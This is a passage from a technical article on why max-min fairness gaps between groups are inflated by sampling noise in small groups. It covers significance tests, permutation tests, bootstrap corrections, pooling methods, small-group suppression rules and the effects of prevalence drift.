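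A larger gap among many groups can also be real. Mussard and colleagues note that with more groups, it is more likely that at least one is truly hard to classify. In their image data, where each group combines a subject with an artistic style, worst-group accuracy on two of the data sets dropped to zero or nearly zero as they added subjects and styles. The drop alone isn't enough to tell how much of it is noise, but Mussard and colleagues think the likely reason for it is the small size of these data sets, which makes results for individual groups more variable.

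### One small group among large ones

Real groups are rarely the same size, and one small group can dominate the result. Take four groups of 2,000 people, again with a true accuracy of 0.8 in each. The expected gap is 0.018. The next table shows what happens when the auditor adds a fifth group with the same true accuracy:

| Size of the fifth group | Expected gap under equality |
|---|---|
| No fifth group | 0.018 |
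| 2,000 | 0.021 |
| 200 | 0.03 |
| 40 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.33 |

Adding a fifth group of 2,000 people hardly changes the gap, but adding one of 40, which is 0.5% of the sample, more than triples it. The standard error for 40 people is 0.063, seven times that of the large groups, whose accuracies fall in a narrow range. The small group therefore has the highest or lowest accuracy about 86% of the time, and the audit then appears to show that the model favours or fails it.

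The most extreme case is a group with one member, whose accuracy can only be 0 or 1. *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (2026) gives a similar example for algorithms that sort people into clusters. If the population is split evenly between two clusters, a subgroup with one member falls entirely in one of them, so its distribution differs from the population's as much as any subgroup's could. The paper therefore multiplies each subgroup's disparity by the subgroup's share of the population, which is the kind of weighting Molina and Loiseau object to.

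Tiny groups are common. In the Adult income data, a standard benchmark with nearly 49,000 people, Lum and colleagues found that some combinations of race and gender contain fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band contain just one. A max-min gap across these combinations would depend heavily on whether the model is right about a few individuals.

The same effect is well known from league tables of schools and hospitals, where small institutions tend to appear at both the top and the bottom because their results vary more from year to year. Suppose every hospital has a true death rate of 4% for some operation. A hospital that performs 50 operations a year has a 13% chance of no deaths, which would put it at the top of the table. It has a 14% chance of four or more deaths, at least twice the true rate, which could put it at the bottom. For a hospital with 2,000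 operations, both results are practically impossible. Someone who looked at only one end of the table might conclude that small hospitals are safer or more dangerous than large ones, even though the true rate is the same everywhere.

Noise in a small group also affects measures that use only the lowest or highest group value. Octadion and colleagues simulated four groups whose prediction sets were equally reliable, with a target of 0.90, and made two much smaller than the others. The lowest of the four values averaged 0.842 when each small group had 13 cases for setting the thresholds, and 0.880 when each had 250.

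The simplest remedy is to leave out groups below a minimum size, but this can hide real disparities. Healthy People, a US government programme that sets ten-year health goals, once had a similar rule. Talih and Huang (2016), in *Measuring Progress Toward Target Attainment and the Elimination of Health Disparities*, explain that up to 2010 the programme compared each group with the one that had the best rate, but only if that rate's standard error was less than 10% of the rate. Otherwise it used the next-best group that met this condition. The reported differences tended to be smaller as a result, and the programme dropped the rule for the following decade. The rule probably excluded some small groups whose rates were best by chance, but it would also have excluded a small group that was truly healthier than the rest. A more serious objection, raised by Lum and colleagues, is that excluding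 small groups from audits of models may further marginalize people who are already marginalized.

However, keeping a tiny group in the audit doesn't guarantee that its problems will be found. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that a group with only a few members may provide no conclusive evidence of unfair treatment, no matter how large the observed disparity is. The lack of data that produces false alarms also makes real problems hard to prove.

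### Comparing a gap by age with a gap by language

Lum and colleagues tested the effect of the number of groups in a simulation. They divided 5,000 people evenly into K groups, with K from 5 to 150, and spaced the groups' true performance evenly between a lower bound and 0.9. In one version the lower bound was also 0.9, so all groups had the same true performance. They drew a random number of correct predictions for each group and computed six summary measures from the results. They then compared these with the same measures computed from the true performance, averaging over 1,000 repetitions.

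The six measures were the max-min gap, the ratio of the maximum to the minimum, the largest and the average distance from the mean, the variance, and the generalized entropy index, a measure of inequality from economics. All six were too high on average, and the excess in each grew with the number of groups. If every group's true value were 0.9, the average max-min gap in the sample would be about 0.02 with 5 groups and 0.21 with 100.

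They also proved that three of the measures are biased upwards, but for the max-min gap they relied on the simulation. The argument about the highest and lowest estimates shows that the max-min gap is also biased upwards, although it doesn't give the exact size of the excess. For the variance, the excess is exactly the average of the groups' squared standard errors, so the variance can be corrected by subtracting an estimate of that average. No equally simple correction exists for the max-min gap, because its excess depends on the unknown distances between the true values.

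The excess matters most when a team compares groupings. In an example from Lum and colleagues, a data set has 15 age groups and 40 languages. Suppose 5,000 people are spread evenly across the age groups and across the languages, and the model's true accuracy is 0.8 for everyone. The expected gap is then 0.08 by age and 0.15 by language. A team that used the gaps to set priorities would work on language first, although the model has no disparity on either variable.

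The variable with more groups doesn't always have the larger excess. Lum and colleagues caution that the pattern in their simulation depends on equal group sizes, and that a variable with a few uneven groups may behave differently. The five groups in the earlier example, four of 2,000 people and one of 40, have an expected gap of 0.06, while dividing the same 8,040 people into ten equal groups would give 0.04. Before comparing two gaps, an analyst needs the size of every group as well as the number of groups.

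An ordinary significance test doesn't solve the problem if it doesn't account for how the extreme groups were chosen. Since 2010, Healthy People has used the max-min gap under the name "maximal rate difference". It divides the gap by the combined standard error of the highest and lowest groups, √(σ₁² + σ₂²), and calls the result significant if it exceeds 1.645. This would give false alarms in about 5% of cases if the analyst had named in advance which group should be higher. Talih and Huang acknowledge that the method treats the order of the groups as known, although the analyst picks the extremes after seeing the data. If all groups have the same standard error σ, the gap is significant when it exceeds 1.645 × √2 × σ, or 2.33σ, which is also the average gap among five truly equal groups. Five equal groups would therefore show a significant disparity 47% of the time.

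This inflation is small when samples are large and gaps are wide. In one of the programme's examples, health insurance in 2013 covered 94.8% of Americans aged 25 to 64 with an advanced degree and 56.7% of those who had not finished high school, a gap of 38.1 percentage points across six levels of education. The largest standard error of any group was 0.87 points, so noise could have added at most 2.2 points to the gap on average. The actual excess was almost certainly close to zero, because both extreme groups were many standard errors away from their nearest neighbours.

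Work on intersectional fairness compares groups defined by several attributes at once, which are often numerous and small. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) defines the "resolution limit" as the point at which statistical uncertainty exceeds the disparity being measured. In the example with 5,000 people and a true accuracy of 0.8, noise alone produces an average gap of 0.05 with nine equal groups, and three attributes with two or three values each usually define more than nine. A model trained to reduce such chance disparities fits the noise in small groups, which the paper calls "fairness overfitting".

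### Effects on a gap tracked over time

The same noise can create apparent trends. Suppose an organization has ten groups with 500 cases each per month, and a true accuracy of 0.8 in all of them. The expected gap is 0.055. If the number of cases falls to 125 per group in a quiet month, the expected gap doubles to 0.11, although true accuracy is still 0.8 in every group. At the usual 500 cases per month, switching from monthly to quarterly reports triples the number of cases in each report and lowers the expected gap from 0.055 to 0.032.

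Averaging monthly gaps doesn't remove the excess. The mean of twelve monthly gaps fluctuates less than a single month's gap, but its expected value is still 0.055 because every month's figure is too high for the same reason. Combining the year's cases within each group before computing one gap lowers the expected value to 0.016. This is only appropriate if the groups' true values stayed roughly constant during the year, since combining the data would otherwise average out real changes.

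Choosing among models adds another source of error. Marchenko and Somov compared 36 alternative prompts with an original one on the comments grouped by identity. The best of them raised the lowest group's balanced accuracy by 0.019. But if none of the 36 had been better than the original, the luckiest would still have gained 0.027 on average. On all three of their tasks, this gain from luck was about three times as large for the worst group as for the whole test set. Similarly, a team that tests many models and deploys the one with the smallest max-min gap will often pick one that was lucky in the test. Its gap is likely to be wider in the first month of use, even if neither the model nor the population has changed.

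## Putting uncertainty on a gap

Sampling noise produces a gap even when the groups don't truly differ, so an analyst has to check whether an observed gap is larger than chance would plausibly produce. Estimating the size of the true gap is harder, because the standard tools for measuring uncertainty work badly on the difference between a maximum and a minimum.

### Testing whether the groups differ

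The simplest test divides the gap by the standard error of one group's estimate, Q = Ĝ/σ. If all K groups have the same true value, Q behaves like the range of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The probability that this range is at most q is

K ∫ φ(z) [Φ(z + q) − Φ(z)]^(K−1) dz

In this formula z is the lowest draw, which can be any of the K, and the other K − 1 draws must all fall between z and z + q. Setting the probability to 95% gives a critical value of q, which truly equal groups exceed in only 5% of samples. Statisticians call Q the studentized range when the standard error comes from the data. For 5,000 people in equal groups and a true accuracy of 0.8, the test works out as follows:

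| Groups | Standard error | Expected gap under equality | 5% critical value of Q | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 2.77 | 0.022 |
| 5 | 0.013 | 0.029 | 3.86 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 0.018 | 0.055 | 4.47 | 0.080 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 0.094 | 5.01 | 0.13 |

With ten groups, a gap of 0.055 is average, and only a gap above 0.080 is significant. The critical value for two groups is 2.77, which is 1.96 × √2, so the test is the same as the ordinary two-sided comparison of two rates. For five groups, the critical value is 3.86. The Healthy People rule described earlier used 2.33 for any number of groups, which is why it gave so many false alarms.

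The critical values assume that the groups' estimates are independent, approximately normal and equally precise, and that the samples are large enough to estimate the standard error accurately. The estimates are not independent if the same person is counted in two groups, such as women and people over 50.

Real data usually violate the assumption of equal precision, so the Tukey–Kramer method gives each pair of groups its own threshold, (q/√2) × √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²). In the earlier example of four groups of 2,000 people and one of 40, all with a true accuracy of 0.8, the threshold is 0.035 for two large groups and 0.17 for a large group and the small one. A difference of 0.04 between two large groups would therefore be significant, but a difference of 0.10 involving the small group would not. This means the pair that sets the max-min gap is not always the pair with the strongest evidence of a difference.

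### Permutation tests

When the normal approximation fails, an analyst can use a permutation test. The test shuffles the group labels across the sample thousands of times, keeping each group's size the same, and recalculates the gap after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. The method requires no table of critical values and works for any base metric.

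However, shuffling simulates a world in which the groups are alike in every respect, not just in the base metric. DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, show that the test can be very inaccurate when two groups have the same average performance but differ in other ways. Suppose a speech recogniser has the same average error rate for a group of 100 speakers and a group of 1,000, but the variance among speakers is four times as high in the small group. Shuffling mixes the small group with the less variable large one, and so understates how much the small group's average can vary. By their formulas, a test that should give false alarms 5% of the time would do so about 25% of the time. They add that some open-source fairness packages contain permutation tests that are invalid for their stated purpose.

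This problem doesn't arise for accuracy or selection rate, since two groups with the same rate of correct predictions also have the same variance. For true positive rates, DiCiccio and colleagues discuss shuffling the group labels only among people whose true outcome is positive, which allows the groups to differ in prevalence. Their more general remedy is to divide the difference by its standard error before comparing it with the shuffled results. They treat only two groups, but with more, an analyst can divide each pair's difference by its standard error and test the largest ratio.

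This also makes the test more sensitive when group sizes differ. With the raw gap, the group of 40 in the earlier example produces chance gaps large enough to push the threshold to about 0.13. The test would then usually miss a real difference of 0.06 between two groups of 2,000, although that difference is nearly five standard errors.

When an audit uses the same test items for every group, the right procedure is to compare each item with its counterpart. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, measured how strongly ten language models favoured stereotyped sentences in English and in seven translations. If language made no difference, each item's score would be as likely to rise in translation as to fall. Kumar therefore flipped the signs of the item-level changes at random 20,000 times and checked how often the average change was as large as the observed one. After correction for multiple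 tests, 28 of the 70 combinations of model and language showed a significant drop, while none of 30 comparisons between original and reworded English items did.

Kumar also added shifts of known size to the scores to check how often the test would detect a real change. With about 360 items, it detected a shift of 0.06 in 94% of runs, but a shift of 0.02 in only 19%. A non-significant result from a small sample is therefore weak evidence that groups are equal.

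### Why the ordinary bootstrap misleads

A test of equality doesn't give the size of the true gap, so an analyst would want a 95% confidence interval, which should contain the true gap in 95% of repeated audits. The share of audits in which it actually does is called the interval's coverage.

The bootstrap is the usual way to get an interval for a complicated statistic. It resamples each group's data with replacement, keeping the group the same size, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. It then calculates the gap across the new samples, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting gaps as the ends of the interval.

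The bootstrap interval fails for the max-min gap because the resampled group values contain two layers of noise. The original estimate M̂ varies around the true value M with variance σ², and the resampled estimate varies around M̂ with roughly the same variance, so its total variance around M is about 2σ². For the ten equal groups in the table above, the sample gap averages 0.055, but the gap in the resamples averages about 0.078. The added noise moves the interval even farther from the true gap.

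If all groups are equal, the true gap is zero, and the interval almost never contains it, because at least 2.5% of the resamples would have to give every group exactly the same value. More data may not solve the problem, because a maximum has a kink where two groups tie. An error that raises either group raises the maximum, but an error that lowers only one of them leaves it unchanged. *Improved small-sample inference for functions of parameters in the k-sample multinomial problem* (2024) gives this kink as the reason to expect poor bootstrap intervals for the largest of several equal proportions, even in large samples. In its simulations, coverage was also below the intended level at small and moderate sample sizes.

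Healthy People 2030, an official health programme, uses a version of this procedure. According to its *About Disparities Data*, it draws 25,000 sets of group rates from normal distributions centred on the observed rates and calculates the difference between the highest and lowest rates in each set. Unlike the earlier significance test, this accounts for uncertainty about which groups have the highest and lowest rates. But the draws again add noise to already noisy rates, so the interval will tend to be too high when the groups' rates are close together. For wide gaps measured in large surveys, the error should be negligible.

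In very small groups, the bootstrap instead understates the uncertainty. If a group has six truly positive cases and the model detects all six, every resample gives a true positive rate of 1.00 and the interval has no width. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, runs from 0.61 to 1.00. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* reports that bootstrap intervals in small intersectional groups are off-centre and too narrow, and sometimes undefined because a resample contains no cases of the kind the metric needs. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) recommends Bayesian intervals whenever any count in a group's table is below 10. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing subgroups, uses Wilson intervals for metrics such as accuracy and sensitivity, and a special method for the AUC in groups of 50 or fewer. These methods give sound intervals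 for each group, but not for the difference between the highest and the lowest.

Comparing two models doesn't cancel the error either. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, give an example with groups of 500 and 2,000 cases. The old model has a true rate of 0.50 in both groups. The new model has a true rate of 0.50 in the large group and 0.55 in the small one, so the true gap grows by 5 percentage points. Noise inflates the old model's gap by 1.99 points on average and the new model's by 0.04, so the measured increase averages only 3.05 points.

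The results also depend on how the analyst turns resamples into an interval. A percentile interval uses the percentiles of the resampled estimates as its endpoints, while a "basic" interval reflects them around the original estimate. In 2,000 simulated audits that compared a regularly updated model with an unchanged one, switching from percentile to basic intervals lowered coverage from 92.20% to 84.55%, although the data, the resamples and the widths of the intervals were identical. Correct verdicts on whether the gap had changed by more than half a point rose from 78 to 376, but wrong verdicts rose from 3 to 43. Thirteen of those 43 were verdicts that updating had reduced the disparity when it hadn't. An organisation that chose basic intervals because they gave more definite answers would also be falsely reassured more often.

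### Correcting the variance twice

Lum and colleagues found a four-step method to repair the bootstrap for the variance between groups, but not for the max-min gap.

1. Calculate the variance of the observed group values, V = Σ(M̂ₖ − mean)²/(K − 1).
2. Estimate each squared standard error as M̂ₖ(1 − M̂ₖ)/nₖ and subtract their average from V, which removes the excess described earlier. Set a negative result to zero. Statisticians have used this correction since the 1950s, for example to measure how much results differ between medical studies.
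3. Resample each group and calculate V* from the resampled values M*ₖ, as in an ordinary bootstrap. The variance of each M*ₖ around its true value is 2Mₖ(1 − Mₖ)/nₖ − Mₖ(1 − Mₖ)/nₖ², which is nearly twice the original squared standard error.
4. Subtract the average of this larger quantity from V*, using M*ₖ in place of the unknown Mₖ. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results form the interval.

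The second correction matters because the first one removes only half of the noise from a resample. If 100 groups of 50 people all have a true accuracy of 0.8, the true variance between groups is zero, but the variance averages 0.0032 in the sample and 0.0063 in the resamples. Subtracting the noise only once leaves about 0.003, so the interval still lies above zero.

Lum and colleagues tested the intervals on 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups. Group sizes were either all 50 or ranged from 10 to 90, and true performance was either 0.8 everywhere or spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9. The table shows the coverage of 95% intervals over 1,000 repetitions:

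| True performance | Group sizes | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Corrected twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Equal | Unequal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal | Equal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When all groups perform equally, the true gap is zero, and the double-corrected interval can miss it only by being too high. This helps explain why its coverage exceeds 95%. The uncorrected interval does badly even when the groups' performance ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, a far larger spread than most audits would find.

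They then applied the method to the Adult income data, training a model to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The test data contain five racial groups, one with 86% of the people and another with 0.9%, and eight age bands, the oldest with 0.1%. For the true positive rate, the uncorrected intervals excluded zero for both race and age, so an auditor would have reported a clear disparity. The double-corrected intervals included zero. The uncorrected result is weak evidence of a disparity, because such an interval excludes zero almost regardless of the data. The corrected result doesn't establish equality either, because the smallest groups contain too few high earners to rule out a real disparity.

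The method's main drawback is that it gives no interval for the max-min gap itself. A team that reports the gap can still use the double-corrected variance to check whether the groups differ at all. Its square root, the standard deviation between groups, is in the same units as the gap.

### Margins of error in face recognition

*Statistical Methods for Testing Equity of False Non Match Rates* (Schuckers, Fatima and colleagues, 2023) avoids the doubled noise in another way. A false non-match occurs when a face recognition system fails to recognise that two images show the same person. The method resamples people rather than individual comparisons, because errors for the same person tend to occur together. Each resample records the largest distance between any category's error rate and its rate in the original data. The margin of error M is a high percentile of these distances, which is the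 97.5th for a 95% interval or the 95th for a 90% interval. A category counts as different if its error rate is farther than M from the overall rate.

Each distance is measured from the observed rate to the resampled rate, so it contains only one layer of noise. The margin, M, comes from the largest distance in each resample, so it also allows for the number of categories. M applies to differences from the overall rate rather than to the max-min gap, but if every category lies within M of the overall rate, the gap can't exceed 2M.

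They simulated a system with an error rate of 0.025 and ten attempts per person, and divided the people at random into three, four or six categories. They also calculated a ratio margin, which compares rates by division instead of subtraction. The table shows the average 95th percentiles, which are the margins for a 90% interval:

| People | Categories | Margin of error | Ratio margin |
|---|---|---|---|
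| 400 | 3 | 0.0177 | 2.66 |
| 400 | 4 | 0.0221 | 8.20 |
| 400 | 6 | 0.0303 | 290 |
| 1,200 | 3 | 0.0099 | 1.64 |
| 1,200 | 6 | 0.0162 | 2.52 |

With 400 people, going from three categories to six raised the margin by 71%. At 0.0303, the margin is larger than the error rate, so a category with twice the average error rate would not stand out. The ratio margin became useless because a category with few errors can have almost none in a resample, and dividing by a rate close to zero gives an enormous ratio. Tripling the number of people brought the ratio margin back to 2.52. For rare errors in small groups, a difference is a much safer summary than a ratio.

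In mugshots of 13,160 people, the overall error rate was 0.0296. The 95% interval across all seven categories of race, gender and age had a margin of 0.0094, so its limits were 0.0202 and 0.0390. The rates for white people (0.0530) and women (0.0566) were above the upper limit. The rate for people aged 17 to 30 (0.0347) was within the interval, but that group fell outside the 90% ratio limits for age alone. Because conclusions can depend on the approach, Schuckers and colleagues advise choosing the set of categories before looking at the results.

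### Borrowing information from other groups

Better intervals show how little is known about a small group, but they don't make its estimate more accurate. Pooling methods try to do that by combining a group's own data with a prediction based on the other groups. The classic version is the Fay–Herriot model of 1979, which survey statisticians developed for small areas. Let m be the prediction for a group, σ² the squared standard error of its own estimate, and τ² the variance of the true values around their predictions. The pooled estimate is

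γM̂ + (1 − γ)m, where γ = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

The weight γ is close to 1 for a large group, so the pooled estimate stays near the group's own, and close to 0 for a tiny group. Suppose the prediction for every group is the average accuracy, 0.85, and true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.04. A group with an observed accuracy of 0.70 then gets a pooled estimate of 0.71 if it has 2,000 members, but 0.80 if it has 40.

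Newer methods mostly improve the prediction. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) predicts each group's performance from its race, age and gender and from other facts such as previous hospital visits. An estimate for older Hispanic women can then use results from other older people, other Hispanic people and other women. The regression also has a separate term for every combination, so it can reproduce the raw group values if the data support them. A penalty on the terms, which the analyst tunes by cross-validation, controls how far the estimates move towards a common average.

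Herlihy and colleagues tested structured regression on hospital records of diabetes patients. They divided a sample of 5,000 patients into 32 groups by race, age and gender, eight of which had fewer than ten members. Structured regression was much more accurate than separate estimates, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Two simpler pooling methods did about as well, but the researchers knew of no standard way to calculate confidence intervals for them. For structured regression, they used a specialised bootstrap, which gave intervals with close to the intended coverage that were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones.

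*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) treats each group's true value as a sum of random effects: one shared by all groups, one for each attribute, such as sex or age, and one for the particular combination of attributes. It uses a formula for the expected error to estimate how large each kind of effect tends to be, so it needs no separate data for tuning. It can also use summary results from other customers of the same model. On census data, evaluated separately for each of 50 states and territories, this roughly halved the typical error when data were scarce and improved the estimates for all but two.

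Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, start with an estimate for each category of tasks or conversations, based on a random sample with known outcomes. They adjust it using information available for every case, such as an AI judge's grades, and then apply a Fay–Herriot model to the adjusted estimates. A form of cross-validation helps the analyst choose how much to pool the categories, if at all.

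Pooling can make estimates less accurate for small groups that truly differ from the rest. In the example above, it lowers the typical error for groups of 40 from 0.056 to 0.033, averaged over all groups of that size. But if one of them has a true accuracy of 0.70, its pooled estimate will average 0.80, which understates its disadvantage by two-thirds, and its typical error will rise from 0.07 to 0.10. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a study of educational tests, also reports that heavy pooling increased the error in very small groups when the data they borrowed from differed from their own. The method it proposes adjusts how much each group borrows.

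Pooled estimates also give a max-min gap that is too small. In the same example, with ten groups of 40 people, the true gap averages 0.12, while the raw estimates give an average gap of 0.21 and the pooled estimates give 0.07. Khodak and colleagues warn that their method is biased towards finding less disparity and could make a model look fairer than it is, so they urge analysts to examine confidence intervals as well. A Bayesian analyst can reduce the problem by drawing many complete sets of plausible group values from the statistical model and calculating the gap in each set. These gaps are the right size on average if the statistical model's assumptions about how groups vary are correct.

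None of these calculations corrects for an unrepresentative sample. Kawano and colleagues took conversations that users had rated and made rejected responses about twice as likely as others to be sampled. The error did not shrink as the sample grew, and 95% intervals contained the true value well under 95% of the time. A company that checks its model mainly on cases that drew complaints would have this problem in every group, perhaps to different degrees.

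### Leaving small groups out

Many organisations leave out noisy groups. Dropping a group can only narrow the max-min gap or leave it unchanged, so the reported gap depends partly on the rule for dropping groups.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated tools in hiring or promotion to have had a bias audit within the preceding year. The auditor calculates each category's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the highest category's rate. The *Bias Audit* provision in the Rules of the City of New York lets the auditor leave out of this calculation any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must still include the reason for the exclusion, the number of applicants in the category and its selection rate. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection,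 lists the 2% option among the changes made after public comments.

The rules contain a sample audit of 2,571 applicants that shows the effect. Among combinations of sex and race, the lowest impact ratio is 0.789, for Native American or Alaska Native women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. This is below 0.8, the customary US warning line in hiring. If the tool had selected one more of these women, their ratio would have been 0.90. If the auditor leaves out categories with less than 2% of applicants, the lowest ratio becomes 0.806, for Black men, of whom the tool selected 95 out of 226. The max-min gap falls only from 11.0 to 10.2 percentage points, but no ratio is below the warning line.

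But a category's share of applicants is a poor measure of how reliable its selection rate is. Among a million applicants, an auditor could leave out a category of 19,000 people because it falls below 2%, even though its selection rate would be extremely precise. In the rules' second sample audit, which has 168 applicants, categories of only four people exceed 2% and must stay in. One of them ties for the highest selection rate, and every ratio depends on that rate.

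The US National Center for Health Statistics instead uses rules based on precision, and prints an asterisk in place of any figure it suppresses. *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) requires suppression of any percentage based on fewer than 30 people, or on the equivalent of fewer than 30 after accounting for the survey's design. It also requires suppression if the 95% confidence interval is at least 30 percentage points wide, or if it is more than 5 points wide and wider than 130% of the estimate.

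In model audits, these limits would allow estimates from some fairly small groups. An accuracy of 80% from 30 people just fails because its interval is 31 percentage points wide, but the same accuracy from 40 people passes. The outcome also depends on whether the analyst reports accuracy or the error rate. If a model is wrong for 2 of 40 people, the analyst would have to suppress the 5% error rate, because its interval is more than three times as wide as the estimate, but could report the 95% accuracy with a footnote that the error rate may be unreliable.

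The argument for such rules is that readers tend to take a printed number at face value, and a gap that depends on one or two people can set off a pointless investigation or discredit the audit. But the rules leave out the same groups every time. Herlihy and colleagues note that analysts often merge small groups into an "other" category, whose members may have little in common, and that this can hide harms specific to one group. *Reliability of Estimates*, a National Center for Health Statistics tutorial for users of its survey data, suggests combining survey cycles or merging groups to reach an adequate sample. For an audit, combining cycles is usually better because it keeps the group distinct, although it delays the result and assumes that performance has been stable.

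Leaving a group out of the headline gap is easier to defend than leaving it out of the report. New York requires publication of the excluded category's rate and size, which preserves some of the evidence, and a confidence interval beside the rate would show how imprecise it is. An organisation can also deliberately collect extra cases from small groups. This doesn't distort the max-min gap, because each group's value is calculated from its own cases. For a group with an accuracy of 0.8, going from 40 cases to 400 would reduce the standard error from 0.063 to 0.020.

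## How the gap moves when data drift

Sampling noise can move the measured gap even when nothing else has changed. Drift can move the true gap because it changes the groups' true values. The size and direction of drift's effect depend on which groups it affects, where they rank and which base metric the analyst chooses.

### The change between two dates

Let a be the group with the highest true value at the first date and b the group with the lowest, so that G = M_a − M_b. Write ΔM for the change in a group's value by the second date. If a and b are still the extreme groups then,

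ΔG = ΔM_a − ΔM_b

The gap widens if the top group gains more, or loses less, than the bottom group. The other groups do not affect the gap as long as they stay in between.

If the extreme groups change, the formula needs two more terms. Let i be the new top group and j the new bottom group, and let M′ stand for values at the second date. Then

ΔG = (ΔM_a − ΔM_b) + (M′_i − M′_a) + (M′_b − M′_j)

The second term is the new top group's lead over the old top group, and the third is how far the new bottom group is below the old one. Neither can be negative, so the gap is never smaller than the current difference between the original two groups.

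The table shows four possible changes in a model's accuracy for groups A to D:

| | A | B | C | D | Max-min gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| All groups fall by 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Only A falls | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| B and C fall | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| A and D trade places | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

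The gap stays at 0.08 when all groups fall by the same amount, as in the earlier example. It also stays at 0.08 when B and C fall to D's level, because the highest and lowest groups have not moved.

When only A's accuracy falls, its lead over D shrinks from 0.08 to 0.02, but the gap narrows only to 0.06 because B, at 0.88, is now the highest group. If A declines steadily, the gap narrows until A reaches 0.88, stays at 0.06 until A drops below D's 0.82, and then widens. When A reaches 0.80, the gap is back to 0.08, as it was when A was at 0.90. The plotted line bends each time a different group becomes the highest or lowest, even though A declines at a constant rate.

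When A and D trade places at a steady pace, they meet halfway at 0.86. B is then the highest group at 0.88, so the gap is only 0.02. A monthly chart would show the gap almost disappearing and then returning, while comparing only the first and last months would show no change.

### Prevalence drift

Collecting the terms that contain the prevalence p in the earlier formula for the selection rate gives

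selection rate = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If these two rates stay fixed, each additional percentage point of prevalence raises the selection rate by TPR − FPR points.

Suppose two groups both have a true positive rate of 0.80, a false positive rate of 0.10 and a prevalence of 0.30. The prevalence then rises to 0.45 in one of them, and the model and its threshold remain the same:

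| Base metric | Group at 0.30 | Group at 0.45 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Selection rate | 0.310 | 0.415 | 0.105 |
| Accuracy | 0.870 | 0.855 | 0.015 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.09 |

The positive predictive value is the share of selected people who are truly positive. The gap in accuracy is small because sensitivity (0.80) and specificity (0.90) are close here. As *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* explains, accuracy changes with prevalence in proportion to the difference between the two.

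Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study drift in which prevalence changes by different amounts in different groups, while P(X | Y, A), the distribution of inputs among people with a given outcome in a given group, stays the same. Each group's true and false positive rates then stay fixed, as they do under ordinary prevalence drift. The gaps in these rates therefore cannot change, but the gaps in selection rate and positive predictive value can.

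In a simulation with two groups, the sum of the absolute differences in true and false positive rates stayed near 0.03 at every level of drift, while the gap in selection rates rose from near zero to more than 0.2. The data were generated to satisfy the paper's assumption, so the simulation confirms the algebra but doesn't show how often real drift takes this form.

They also prove that a useful classifier rarely keeps selection rates equal when prevalence changes. With two groups, the rates stay equal only if the change in prevalence multiplied by TPR − FPR is the same in both. If TPR − FPR is 0.70 in one group and 0.35 in the other, prevalence must change twice as much in the second group. The theorem conflicts with a remark in the paper suggesting that equal proportional changes in prevalence would also be enough. For example, if prevalence rises by half in both groups, from 0.30 to 0.45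 in one and from 0.20 to 0.30 in the other, and TPR − FPR is 0.70 in both, their selection rates rise by 0.105 and 0.07.

The selection gap can widen without the model getting worse. A perfect classifier selects all the positive cases and no others, so its selection gap always equals the gap in prevalence. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) cite a more general result that if two groups have equal selection rates, their error rates must add up to at least the difference in their prevalence. With prevalences of 0.30 and 0.45, the error rates of a model with no selection gap must add up to at least 0.15.

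Reducing the selection gap can also widen other gaps. Asiaee and Aryan estimated the new prevalence in each group from cases without known outcomes, then chose a new threshold for each group. In simulated data, this reduced the selection gap from 0.106 to 0.020. But accuracy fell by about two percentage points and the combined gap in error rates rose from 0.029 to about 0.15, which a team tracking only selection rates would miss.

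If the error rates stay fixed, an analyst can forecast some gaps before the outcomes are known. In the example above, a selection rate of 0.415 implies a prevalence of (0.415 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 0.45, and the other metrics follow from that. This is useful for lenders, who may wait years to learn which loans default. But the forecast can't reveal a new gap in true positive rates, because it assumes those rates haven't changed.

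### When prevalence changes the error rates too

The assumption of fixed error rates fails if newly positive people differ from those who were positive before. For example, if a model detects 90% of severe cases of a disease and 60% of mild ones, its true positive rate is 0.80 in a group of 1,000 people with 200 severe and 100 mild cases. If another 150 people in the group develop mild cases, prevalence rises from 0.30 to 0.45 and the true positive rate falls to 0.73. This opens a gap of 0.07 between the group and one whose rate is still 0.80, even though the model still detects each kind of case at the same rate.

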